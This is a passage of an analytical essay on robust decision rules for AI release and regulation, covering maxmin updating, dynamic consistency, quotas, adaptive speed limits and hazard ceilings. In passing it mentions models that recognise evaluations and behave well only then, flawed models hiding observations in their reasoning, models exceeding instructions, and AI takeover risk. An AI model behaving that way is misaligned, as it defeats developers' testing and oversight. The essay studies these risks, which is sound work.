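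If the medians are treated as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian who expects 1% of worlds to be risky when more than about 6% are. But the comparison leaves out a Bayesian who assigns a moderate probability to risk. Pulling the trap arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which arm gives a reward more often, and considered only the next pull, would avoid the trap arm at any probability of risk above 4%. The experiment shows the danger of a badly wrong probability more clearly than it shows a need to give up probabilities. It also covers only very small problems, in which the agent's choices do not change its situation.

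### What carries over to AI releases

The most important numbers in central banks' models remain disputed, despite long records of inflation and interest rates. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, reviews estimates of how inflation responds to economic slack and how central banks respond to inflation, and finds that credible methods can leave a range of values instead of a single one. One difficulty is that inflation appears to respond less to slack when a central bank controls inflation well. Similarly, effective safeguards could lead an AI developer to underestimate how dangerous its models would be without them, because the safeguards prevent the accidents that would have shown the danger.

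Climate policy can draw on physical models. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3°C of long-run warming, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom, compared with 100 times for *p* in the release example. But the results of both climate studies depended mainly on economic damage, future growth or new technology, which researchers understand much less well than the physics.

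There is no long record or established physical theory of AI catastrophe, so a developer cannot copy a penalty parameter or a confidence level from these studies. But it can use their finding that the kind of uncertainty affects whether a robust rule calls for more action or less. A developer unsure how much harm each user could do has a reason to start with few users if harm grows faster than the number of users, as in Brainard's result. If the developer is instead unsure how soon attackers will have similar tools, planning for the worst case may mean giving defenders access early.

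The simulations also give a reason to check how likely the bad case must be before a worst-case choice does better on average. In the release example, if *p* is either 0.0003 or 0.01, holding is better than full release once 0.01 has more than a 7% chance of being right, but it is better than staged release only when that chance exceeds the 59% found earlier.

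## Learning, updating and consistency over time

The analysis so far assumes that the developer decides once and learns nothing afterwards. In practice, developers test models before release, monitor them in use and revise their estimates as results come in. A rule for release decisions must therefore specify how new evidence changes the choice, which is harder for worst-case rules than for a rule that uses a single probability.

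### An evaluation before release

Suppose the developer can run an evaluation that flags a flawed model with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.1. A flawed model therefore passes with probability 0.2, and a sound one with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the flaw after a pass is

0.2p / [0.2p + 0.9(1 − p)]

A developer with a range of probabilities can apply this formula to every value in the range. Theorists call this prior-by-prior updating.

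| | Before the evaluation | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0008 |
| Point estimate | 0.0003 | 0.00007 | 0.0024 |
| Top of the range | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 0.075 |
| Maxmin choice | Hold | Staged release | Hold |
| Choice at the point estimate | Full release | Full release | Staged release |

The maxmin developer plans to release in stages after a pass and hold after a flag. This plan has an expected payoff of 0.54 − 20.4*p*, with a minimum of about 0.34 at *p* = 0.01. Without the evaluation, the developer would hold and get 0, so the evaluation is worth about 0.34 to it. A developer that uses *p* = 0.0003 would release fully without the evaluation and expect a payoff of 0.70. The evaluation changes this developer's choice only after a flag and raises its expected payoff to 0.88, so the evaluation is worth about 0.18 to it.

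The maxmin developer therefore has more reason to pay for this evaluation, but only if it trusts the detection rate of 0.8. If the evaluation catches fewer than about 46% of flawed models, the top of the range stays above 0.006 after a pass, and the developer still holds. A model that recognises evaluations and behaves well during them could push the true detection rate below 46%.

A pass also multiplies the odds at both ends of the range by 2/9, so the range moves down but its top is still about 100 times its bottom. Three independent passes would lower the top to about 0.0001 and allow full release, but the experts would still disagree by a factor of about 100.

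### Plans that the developer later rejects

Updating causes no conflict in this example because *p* = 0.01 is the worst case both before and after the result. Conflicts can arise when the worst-case probability model changes over time.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, show this with Ellsberg's single urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose someone thinks that between 15 and 45 of the balls are black. Bet C pays $100 if the ball drawn is red or yellow, and bet D pays $100 if it is black or yellow. The person may learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing a bet.

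| What the person knows | Lowest expected payoff of C | Lowest expected payoff of D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the ball | $50 | $67 |
| The ball is not yellow | $40 | $33 |
| The ball is yellow | $100 | $100 |

Before learning whether the ball is yellow, the person prefers D. If they learn that it is not yellow, they prefer C, because C then wins only on red and D only on black, and there are 30 red balls but possibly as few as 15 black ones. If they learn that it is yellow, the bets are equally good. The person therefore plans to choose D, although they would not prefer it to C after learning either answer.

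Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use such reversals to argue that Ellsberg's choices are irrational. Someone who does not foresee the reversal might pay a small fee to be able to choose D later, then choose C, which they could have had without the fee. Someone who does foresee it would rather choose D without learning anything, and with the numbers above would pay up to $17 to avoid free information.

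The developer can face a similar reversal. Suppose that after a flag it can hold the AI model and build the cheaper repair tool, which costs 1 and earns 180 if the flaw exists. If the developer does not randomise, the best plan it can choose before the evaluation is to release in stages after a pass and build the tool after a flag. The lowest expected payoff of this plan is 0.45, compared with 0.34 if the developer holds the model after a flag without building the tool. The tool earns most when flaws are likely, which offsets the losses from staged release then.

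Once the evaluation flags the model, the developer doesn't release it, so the tool has no release to offset. The worst case for the tool is then *p* = 0.0008, where it loses 0.86 on average, so the developer abandons the tool. A developer that had publicly promised to build it would want to break that promise, even though the evaluation gave the result the promise was meant for.

### Evidence that widens the range

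Dilation is a stranger problem, in which every possible result of a test widens the range. Suppose the developer is confident that *p* is 0.005, so it plans a staged release with an expected payoff of 0.1. It can first check whether the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be under test. Sound models mention this half the time. Flawed models might mention it more often, because they look for tests, or less often, because they hide what they notice. The developer knows only that a flawed model would mention it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

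*p* could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.008 whether or not the model mentions testing. Staged release has a negative worst case over this range, so a maxmin developer that looks at the reasoning will hold the model back whatever it finds, even though it would do better by its own initial standard if it did not look.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. A defender of ranges can reply that the developer has discovered a real gap in its knowledge, since it does not know what the observation means. But the developer knew about this gap before looking, when the gap did not affect the value of staged release.

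The developer can address this in practice by studying how flawed models behave, for instance by training some models to have the flaw. If it learned that a flawed model mentions testing with probability 0.8, it could release in stages when the model did not mention testing and hold when it did. That would raise its expected payoff from 0.1 to about 0.2. Learning that the probability was 0.2 would be just as useful, but the developer would then hold when the model did not mention testing and release in stages when it did.

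### Enlarging the set

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi argues that these problems come from an unavoidable trade-off among three things a theorist might want: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people still want to carry out later. Savage's axioms secure the last two by ruling out Ellsberg's choices. A theory that allows every attitude to ambiguity must give up at least part of one of the other two.

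Epstein and Schneider keep both kinds of consistency by restricting the set of probability models. They call a set rectangular if taking the probabilities for the next piece of evidence from one model, and the probabilities that apply afterwards from others, always gives a model that is also in the set. They prove that, under their axioms, a maxmin planner is consistent over time exactly when the set is rectangular and the planner updates every model in it by Bayes' rule.

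Making the urn set rectangular requires including models in which anywhere from 18 to 50 balls are red, although the person knows there are 30. The worst case for D then falls to $44, below the $50 for C, so the person prefers C from the start. Consistency therefore removes the choice the theory was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic here, but defend it where people naturally describe uncertainty one step at a time. They also distinguish the models a person thinks possible from the larger set the person uses to decide.

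The distinction matters for the developer with the repair tool. Its smallest rectangular set includes a model in which *p* is 0.0022 after a pass and 0.0008 after a flag, even if no expert believes that failing the evaluation would be better news than passing it. With the enlarged set, the developer never plans to build the tool, so it has no plan to abandon later, but its guarantee is 0.34 instead of 0.45.

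A developer that used a rectangular set could promise to stop after certain results, because it would still want to stop if it saw them. But it would have to settle the order of its evaluations first, since a set can be rectangular for one order of learning and not for another. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that, if every result is possible under every hypothesis, only a single prior works both for someone who sees the data before the truth and for someone who learns the truth first. A developer that added an evaluation halfway through might have to rebuild its set and reconsider its promises.

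Switching to another rule does not necessarily help. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds that the smooth rule needs a similar condition. Minimax regret can also reverse plans, because new information can change which scenario causes the most regret, and losing an option can change the ranking of the rest. In *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), a person plans to search a row of boxes for a prize but reconsiders after each empty one and may give up early.

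The penalty form of robust control satisfies the sure-thing principle, so it avoids reversals if the developer keeps the same reference model and the same θ. The fixed-limit form can produce reversals because its set of models is generally not rectangular.

### Keeping the original plan

The developer can also keep its original set and carry out its original plan even if it later prefers a different one. Hanany and Klibanoff have proposed updating rules under which the planner keeps or drops probability models after new evidence so that the original plan remains the best one. To still want the repair tool after a flag, the developer would have to drop every initial value of *p* below about 0.0007, including its own point estimate of 0.0003.

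Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes people respond to sunk costs. Suppose the person with the urn can pay for an extra $100 prize on yellow. Anyone who buys it plans to bet on black if the ball is not yellow, and anyone who does not buy it plans to bet on red. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, a buyer and a non-buyer face the same bets with the same evidence, but they choose differently because the buyer has already spent money. Siniscalchi replies that letting the past affect later choices is the whole purpose of this approach, though he shares some of the misgivings about it.

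*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) reaches a related result for minimax rules in statistics. To stay consistent with such a rule after seeing the data, a planner must act like a Bayesian who started from the least favourable prior, the one that makes the best achievable result as bad as possible. This prior depends on the options available. It puts *p* at 0.01 for the developer without the repair tool, and at about 0.002 if the developer has the tool and may randomise. The developer therefore cannot interpret the same test result the same way in every decision.

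Under this approach, a developer that has promised to stop does so even if its updated range no longer supports stopping. The promise can still respond to evidence. For example, it can require the developer to hold after a flag until a repaired model passes. But the developer needs something to prevent it from changing its mind. It could put the money for the repair tool in an outside account, or let an outside body decide whether the conditions for release have been met. A published policy may not be enough, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

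### Planning for a change of mind

Siniscalchi accepts that people may change their minds and has them plan for it. A planner first works out what it will want after each result, then chooses the best plan among those it will carry out. The developer with the repair tool foresees that it will not build the tool, so it does not promise to. It would accept a loss of up to about 0.11, the difference between the two guarantees, in exchange for an arrangement that forced it to carry out the better plan.

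On this view, people refuse free information because they cannot commit to how they will use it, not because they dislike information itself. Siniscalchi shows that information never makes a plan worse for people who can make that commitment. In one of his examples, someone must choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black. If they could first learn whether the ball was yellow, and commit to betting on black whenever it was not, they would win if the ball was black or yellow. With the range used above, this would raise their lowest expected payoff from $50 to $67. Without the commitment, they would switch to red after learning that the ball was not yellow, and the information would be worth nothing.

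Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this unconvincing, because a person who foresees the problem could stop being averse to ambiguity. Siniscalchi answers that someone who has considered the consequences and kept the same preferences has made no mistake.

A developer that plans in this way would promise to stop only when it expected to want to stop, so its promises would be weaker but more believable. A regulator would still have to watch for skipped tests, since a company that expects a test to make it stop may prefer not to run it. Requiring the test and fixing the response in advance would deal with both problems.

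### Rebuilding the range

In practice, a risk team may estimate *p* again from the latest data and draw a new range around the new estimate, rather than update its old range. Yanç (2026) shows in *The Price of Relearning* that this can reverse a plan even when every calculation is correct.

In his example, a state is either high or low, and the planner puts the probability of high between 0.3 and 0.7. A signal that is right 80% of the time then indicates high. Updating both ends of the range gives 0.63 to 0.90, but a planner who builds a new range around the updated central estimate of 0.8 might choose 0.7 to 0.9. A gamble that pays 1 if the state is high and loses 1 if it is low has a worst-case expected value of 0.26 under the updated range and 0.4 under the rebuilt one. If the alternative is a sure 0.3, a planner who expects to update both ends plans to take the sure payoff, but chooses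 the gamble after rebuilding the range.

The developer could break a promise to stop at staged release in the same way. After a pass, the top of the updated range is 0.0022, so the developer releases in stages as planned. But if its team decided that five times the new point estimate was now a wide enough margin, the top would be about 0.0003 and the developer would release fully.

Forbidding such revisions would be too strict, because Bayesian updating moves a range without shrinking it in relative terms. Yanç proves that, under fairly general conditions, a method for building ranges that leaves some ambiguity and agrees exactly with earlier ranges cannot also close in on the truth as data arrive. A developer that wants its range to narrow must therefore accept some inconsistency. It can limit the damage by stating in advance which evidence would justify narrowing the range, and by how much.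 It would need to set similar conditions in advance for revising a promised limit on the speed of development.

### Concern that depends on how well the models fit

All these methods update the probabilities within a set of models but do not test whether the whole set is wrong. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies a planner whose concern about this rises when the models fit the data poorly and falls when they fit it well.

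He begins with a Bayesian who does not worry about misspecification. The Bayesian repeatedly bets on a coin, winning 1 for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one, or stays out for a payoff of 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the Bayesian considers only two possibilities, 90% and 40%, and gives them equal weight at first. The data fit 40% better, so the Bayesian grows more certain of it and ends up always betting on tails. The average payoff is then −0.2, which is worse than staying out, and more data never corrects the mistake.

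Lanzani's planner also uses Bayes' rule to weight the models, but values each option by

V = Σ_q μ(q) × min over s of { Σₓ s(x)u(x) + θR(s‖q) }

Here μ(q) is the weight on structured model *q*. The planner applies the penalty form of robust control to each model and averages the results. After *t* observations, it sets the penalty parameter at

θ = c × t / L

where *L* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the best unrestricted distribution than under the best structured model, and *c* is a constant. If a structured model is right, L/t falls towards zero, θ grows without limit, and the planner ends up acting like an ordinary Bayesian. If every model is wrong, L/t settles at the relative entropy between the truth and the closest model.

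For the coin, that relative entropy is about 0.081, so θ settles at *c*/0.081. A planner with *c* below 0.2 eventually declines to bet, which avoids the losses. But it also misses the average gain of 0.2 from betting on heads, because it comes to rely on the 40% model, which favours tails.

Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable *c* keeps the long-run average payoff from falling much below the safe guarantee, and keeps it close to the best possible when the models are nearly right. The right *c* depends on the decision problem. In some problems, a planner whose concern grows too slowly does worse than the safe guarantee, while one whose concern grows too fast stays cautious even when its models are almost right. When all the models are wrong, a planner whose concern grows too fast can end up following a maxmin rule over every distribution that the models do not exclude.

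Behaviour need not settle down over time. In Lanzani's model of a central bank, the bank's models explain the results of a cautious policy well, so it grows more confident and tries an aggressive one. The models explain those results badly, and the bank becomes cautious again. A developer could go through the same cycle if uneventful staged releases led it to a full release that went wrong, but a catastrophe might leave it no chance to return to caution.

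The planner in this model considers only the current choice. Lanzani explains in an earlier version of the paper that this sets aside the problem of consistency over time. The model also assumes many repeated choices, so a developer can apply it more easily to common failures than to catastrophes. Suppose the developer's model puts *p* at 0.0003 when the true value is 0.01. Ten comparable releases would probably reveal no flaw. If they revealed none, *L* would be at most 0.003, and the developer's concern would almost disappear even though its estimate was far too low.

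Common failures give faster feedback. Before a staged release, the developer could predict how often the AI model will exceed its instructions, and lower θ if the prediction proves badly wrong. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence about catastrophes, so the developer could reasonably raise θ more slowly after good results than it lowers θ after bad ones. However, a developer whose models were right all along would then stay cautious longer than necessary.

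## Limits on development speed that hold in the worst case

A regulator usually knows less about a new model than its developer does, and the developer often wants to scale further than the public would like. In three economic models, the regulator chooses limits on scaling that give it the best guaranteed result. In the first, the regulator does not know what the developer will learn. In the second, it does not know the developer's preferences either. In the third, it does not know how much protection safety research will provide. The danger of the technology itself is not ambiguous in any of the three, although nobody can defend an estimate of that danger in the release example.

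### Learning with known probabilities

Earlier work on this question assumed that the regulator knows the probabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about the dangers of a new technology over time. They find that adoption should start slowly and typically speed up later. If the damage from misuse is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth is a reason to adopt more slowly.

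In that model, people learn at the same rate however much they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans objected that people may learn about the harms of AI only by using it. His paper *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because people discover harms sooner and can react to them. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that, except for those who are "really worried", a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. The exception matters here because people can learn about a catastrophe from experience only after it has harmed them.

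The release example has the same two possibilities. If waiting is enough for the flaw to be found, for instance through outside research, holding is worth more than 0. If only real use would reveal it, staged release has an extra value that holding lacks.

Gans also finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. This approach is harder to apply to catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

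A regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that such taxes do not achieve the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. The paper proposes that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

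### A quota for a developer that learns in private

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) drop the assumption that the regulator knows how the developer will learn. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the regulator and developer start with the same probability that it is harmful. The developer learns in private as it scales up, and can stop at any level but cannot return to a lower one. Whatever the evidence, the developer wants to scale at least as far as the regulator would want, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm.

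The ambiguity set contains every way of learning that is consistent with the starting probability, including learning nothing. The regulator still knows the starting probability, what each level of scale is worth in the good and bad cases, and how far the developer has scaled. In the basic version, it also knows the developer's payoffs.

The regulator can charge any amount for each level of scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed fee combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee. Suppose each unit of scale *l* is worth 1 to the developer if the technology is safe and −1 if it is harmful. Society has the same payoffs, except that a harmful technology reduces its payoff by a further 0.01*l*². The starting probability that the technology is harmful is 40%.

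If the developer learns nothing, it expects 0.2*l* and society expects 0.2*l* − 0.004*l*². The quota is the level at which the two together are largest:

0.2l + (0.2l − 0.004l²) = 0.4l − 0.004l²

This is highest at *l* = 50. The fee equals the developer's entire expected gain at that level, 0.2 × 50 = 10. At the quota, society's expected benefits and harms cancel, so the regulator's guarantee is the fee of 10.

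No other scheme can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing and would then pay no more than it expected to gain. This limits the regulator to the maximum of the sum above, which is 10.

The fee and quota also give the regulator at least 10 however the developer learns. Information cannot make the developer less willing to pay the fee, because the developer can ignore it. Within the quota, scaling further adds no charge, so the developer stops early only if it has become pessimistic about the technology. The regulator is more cautious, so it would also want to stop then. Otherwise, the developer stops at the quota, however optimistic it is.

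A tax on each unit of scale gives no such guarantee. If the tax is 0.3 per unit, a developer that has learned nothing does not scale, because it expects to gain only 0.2 per unit before tax. But suppose it can run a test that proves the technology harmful 9% of the time and otherwise lowers the probability of harm to 34%. After the better result, it expects to gain 0.32 per unit, slightly more than the tax, so it scales as far as it can.

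Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The developer is just hopeful enough to continue, while a regulator with the same belief would stop. The table gives the regulator's average payoff, including the revenue it collects, when the developer runs this test.

| Largest scale the developer can reach | Tax of 0.3 per unit | Fee of 10 and quota of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About −2,500 | 17 |
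| 10,000 | About −300,000 | 17 |

The loss under the tax has no limit, because the damage grows with the square of the scale while the tax grows only in proportion to the scale. Any tax below 1 per unit also allows unlimited loss if the test result is slightly better. A tax of 1 or more would prevent this, but it would also stop a developer that knew its technology was safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo work out the worst way of learning for a broad class of taxes. The developer learns nothing at first. After that, bad news could arrive at any time, and each stretch without it leaves the developer just optimistic enough to continue. They consider this pattern natural for rare and extreme harms, where the absence of a disaster looks like evidence of safety. Losses can be unlimited even if the developer dislikes risk, provided the regulator dislikes it more than twice as much. A tax that rises steeply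 enough with scale would also protect the regulator, because the developer would eventually stop.

The quota also stops a developer with excellent evidence of safety, even though both the developer and the regulator would gain from going further. The regulator cannot tell a strongly optimistic developer from a weakly optimistic one, and Koh and Sanguanmoo find that offering the developer a choice of contracts does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

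A regulator that learns for itself can do better by adjusting the quota as its beliefs change. In the example, if evidence the regulator can see lowers the probability of harm to 20%, and it expects no more evidence, the quota rises from 50 to 300. If the evidence instead raises the probability to 45%, the quota falls to 22, and at 50% the quota falls to 0. If the developer has already passed the new quota, the regulator can only stop it from scaling further. A regulator that expects to learn from further scaling may allow somewhat more of it.

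The quota also depends heavily on the starting probability. It changes by a factor of more than 13 between 45% and 20%, and experts' estimates differ by much more than that, with a hundredfold spread. A regulator with only a range of probabilities could calculate the quota from the top of the range, but the theorem does not show that this would give the regulator its best guarantee.

### A speed limit that adapts to news

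A quota limits how far a developer may scale, but not how quickly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds time to the model, so that people can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up may irreversibly expand a technology that turns out to be dangerous, and waiting delays the benefits.

Their adaptive speed limit is a cap on scale for each period. The caps never fall from one period to the next, and each depends only on what the regulator knows at that date and scale. The developer pays nothing up to the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. To set the caps, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself:

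choose l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_T to maximise E[ Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ V(lₜ) ]

Here *lₜ* is the scale in period *t*, V(lₜ) is society's expected payoff in that period, E is the average over what the regulator may learn, and β is a discount factor below 1.

Suppose there are two periods, the payoffs are the same as before, and the probability of harm is 20%. The largest possible scale is 200, and discounting is too slight to matter. By the second period everyone will know whether the technology is harmful. If it is safe, the regulator will allow 200. If it is harmful, the technology will stay at the level it reached in the first period, *l*. The part of society's payoff that depends on *l* is

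(0.6l − 0.002l²) + (−0.2l − 0.002l²) = 0.4l − 0.004l²

The first bracket is the expected payoff in the first period, and the second is the expected harm in the second period from being unable to go back. The best first-period cap is 50, which the regulator raises to 200 after good news and keeps at 50 after bad news. If the regulator expected no news, it would set the cap at 150 in both periods. The prospect of learning therefore makes the early limit much stricter.

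Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives the best guarantee when both the developer's learning and its preferences are ambiguous. No scheme can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan, because the developer may know no more than the regulator.

The rest of the proof shows that no other developer can push the result below that level. Under the cap, the developer can depart from the plan only by going slower. It might do so because it has private bad news or wants to keep its options open until more news arrives. By assumption, the developer gives more weight to gains relative to harms than society does, so if going slower is worthwhile for the developer, it is worthwhile for society too. The proof works backwards from the last period. The scheme has no fee because the regulator in this model does not value revenue.

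The regulator also has no reason to abandon the speed limit later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a scheme time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot find a new scheme that does at least as well against every possible developer and better against some. They prove that, with a finite number of scales, the speed limit is the only scheme that is both robust and time-consistent.

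Every robust scheme must impose the same caps and let the developer reach them without a net charge. Some also pay the developer to scale up towards them. Once development is under way, the regulator would do better to cancel these payments, because a developer without them is more willing to stop early. Unlike a plain speed limit, a scheme with such payments therefore relies on a promise that the regulator will later want to break.

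The consistency depends on the regulator having a single prior probability of harm. If it had a range instead, its own plan could reverse as evidence came in, as the repair-tool plan did. The regulator must also know how it will itself learn and be able to observe the scale and enforce the cap.

The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, for example through safety research or new laws, as long as making it safe is no easier at larger scales. The regulator then includes the chance of a repair in its plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

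### A ceiling on hazard and a deadline

A regulator could also limit the danger directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests capping the existential risk that each frontier company may incur, for example at 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

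The 1% comes from a worked example covering the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap lowers that chance to about 40%, which is about 1% per company per month if three companies share the risk equally over 18 months. The group says it is highly uncertain about these figures. It calls the threshold "enormously high" compared with the aircraft limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also warns that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a poor version of the scheme could displace approaches that are harder to manipulate.

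The proposal also limits delay. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so the United States could slow down for about that long without losing its lead.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can promise both the cap and the deadline. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe would occur per month, given that none has happened yet:

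hazard = [ h(F) + k(F) × speed ] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the best model. The hazard from operating such a model for a month is h(F), and the hazard from each step to a stronger one is k(F). S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. If the total hazard over some period is H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − exp(−H).

Only the productivity of safety research is ambiguous. The regulator knows how hazard rises with capability, how fast computing power grows, and how capability responds to research. Gan infers a central value for productivity by assuming that the safety regime in the worked example cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, as a 12-month pause at the start would. At that value, a month of safety research using 5% of the laboratory's computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

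The regulator can then check whether there is enough time:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month. Gan's ceiling for the three companies together is 0.0492, so safety research must cut the hazard by a factor of about 57. This takes 5.8 halvings.
2. With all computing power in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity. Moving from 5% to 100% of computing power speeds up learning only 2.74 times, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns.
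3. The safety work therefore takes at least 17.2 months. If productivity is a fraction *a* of the fitted value, it takes 17.2/*a* months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may be up to 12 months late, which allows 30 months in all. The work fits only if 17.2/*a* ≤ 30, so *a* must be at least 0.57.

At half the fitted productivity, the safety work alone would take more than 34 months, so no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator that cannot rule out such low productivity has to relax one of them. The threshold of 0.57 is also optimistic, because it assumes that the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no progress on capability.

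### Learn first, then replay

In Gan's solution, called learn-then-replay, the laboratory spends a year doing only safety research and then follows its original development path exactly 12 months late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so it quadruples during that year. Capability research used half of the laboratory's computing power in the original plan, so after the wait the same research needs only an eighth, leaving seven-eighths for safety.

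The policy meets both guarantees if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan's results neither provide a policy that meets both guarantees nor rule one out. The table compares learn-then-replay with full speed, and includes a version that sacrifices less, for a regulator that can rule out productivity below the fitted value.

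| Policy | Productivity | Catastrophe probability | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Fitted value | 75% | 0 |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | 0.69 of fitted value | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | Fitted value | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay | Fitted value | 8% | 4.1% |

The 8% in the second row is calculated with weaker safety research than the 75% is. At three-quarters of the fitted productivity, full speed already carries a risk of 86%, so comparing 8% with 75% understates how much the policy reduces risk within the model. The loss of service is also uneven over time. With a year of learning, customers get no service until month 30, when full service resumes.

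Learning early works because knowledge gained on the first model makes all the later ones safer. At the start, an extra month with the usual amount of safety research cuts total hazard by about 0.12. After month 16, an extra month raises total hazard, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to benefit from what is learned. If half of the early knowledge stopped applying as models advanced, learn-then-replay would need productivity above the fitted value.

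The monthly ceiling alone offers little protection. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The chance is much lower under learn-then-replay because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. Gan suggests that a limit on total hazard would bound that chance directly.

Rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power have the opposite weakness. They make the dates predictable, but the risk still depends on productivity. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power delays completion by a year. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would operate for longer.

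The 75%, the 40%, the 18 months and the year's lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and Gan describes the results as what those judgments imply. If the 75% were lower and the ceiling fell in proportion, the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 would stay the same.

The guarantee covers doubt about safety research, but not a large underestimate of the hazard by a regulator that has already fixed its ceiling. If the true hazard were five times the regulator's estimate, the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.80, and learn-then-replay would need 0.93. In the release example, the top of the hazard range is 33 times the point estimate. If the regulator had underestimated the hazard by that factor, even the fitted productivity would be too low, and the first model would break the ceiling immediately.

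Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so a regulator would have little basis for ruling out a productivity of 0.5. As with the upper limit on *p*, the decision depends on where somebody draws the boundary. Gan's calculation still shows that the most helpful measurement would be how far safety work on current models reduces hazard in stronger ones.

### Rivals that respond

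Koh and Sanguanmoo's models contain a single developer, and Gan represents the rival as a fixed deadline. The results depend heavily on the length of that deadline. If the United States could delay by only six months, the minimum productivity would be 0.72, and learn-then-replay would need 0.91. A real rival would also react, and might speed up or slow down when the leader pauses.

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research, while safety research stays at 5%.

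The model compares how large a cut in hazard would persuade each decision-maker to accept one more month of delay. If one rule binds all three laboratories, the only cost to them is that their profits arrive later, and a cut of 0.25% is enough. A laboratory acting alone bears only a third of the hazard it creates, so it wants three times as large a cut to make up for later profits. It also loses ground in the contest for the prize. With *N* laboratories, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, it requires

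N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

This is 33 times what the laboratories would accept under a common rule.

| Case | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule, and the others respond | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
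| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint alone achieves only about a quarter as much as the common rule. Its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power but continue to race.

The common rule with a 12-month limit still leaves a 47% risk, while learn-then-replay leaves 2% over the same 30 months at the same productivity. Most of the difference arises because laboratories in the racing model use the computing power they free up to serve customers, while under learn-then-replay they use it for safety research. A speed limit that doesn't account for how laboratories use this computing power would miss much of the benefit of delay.

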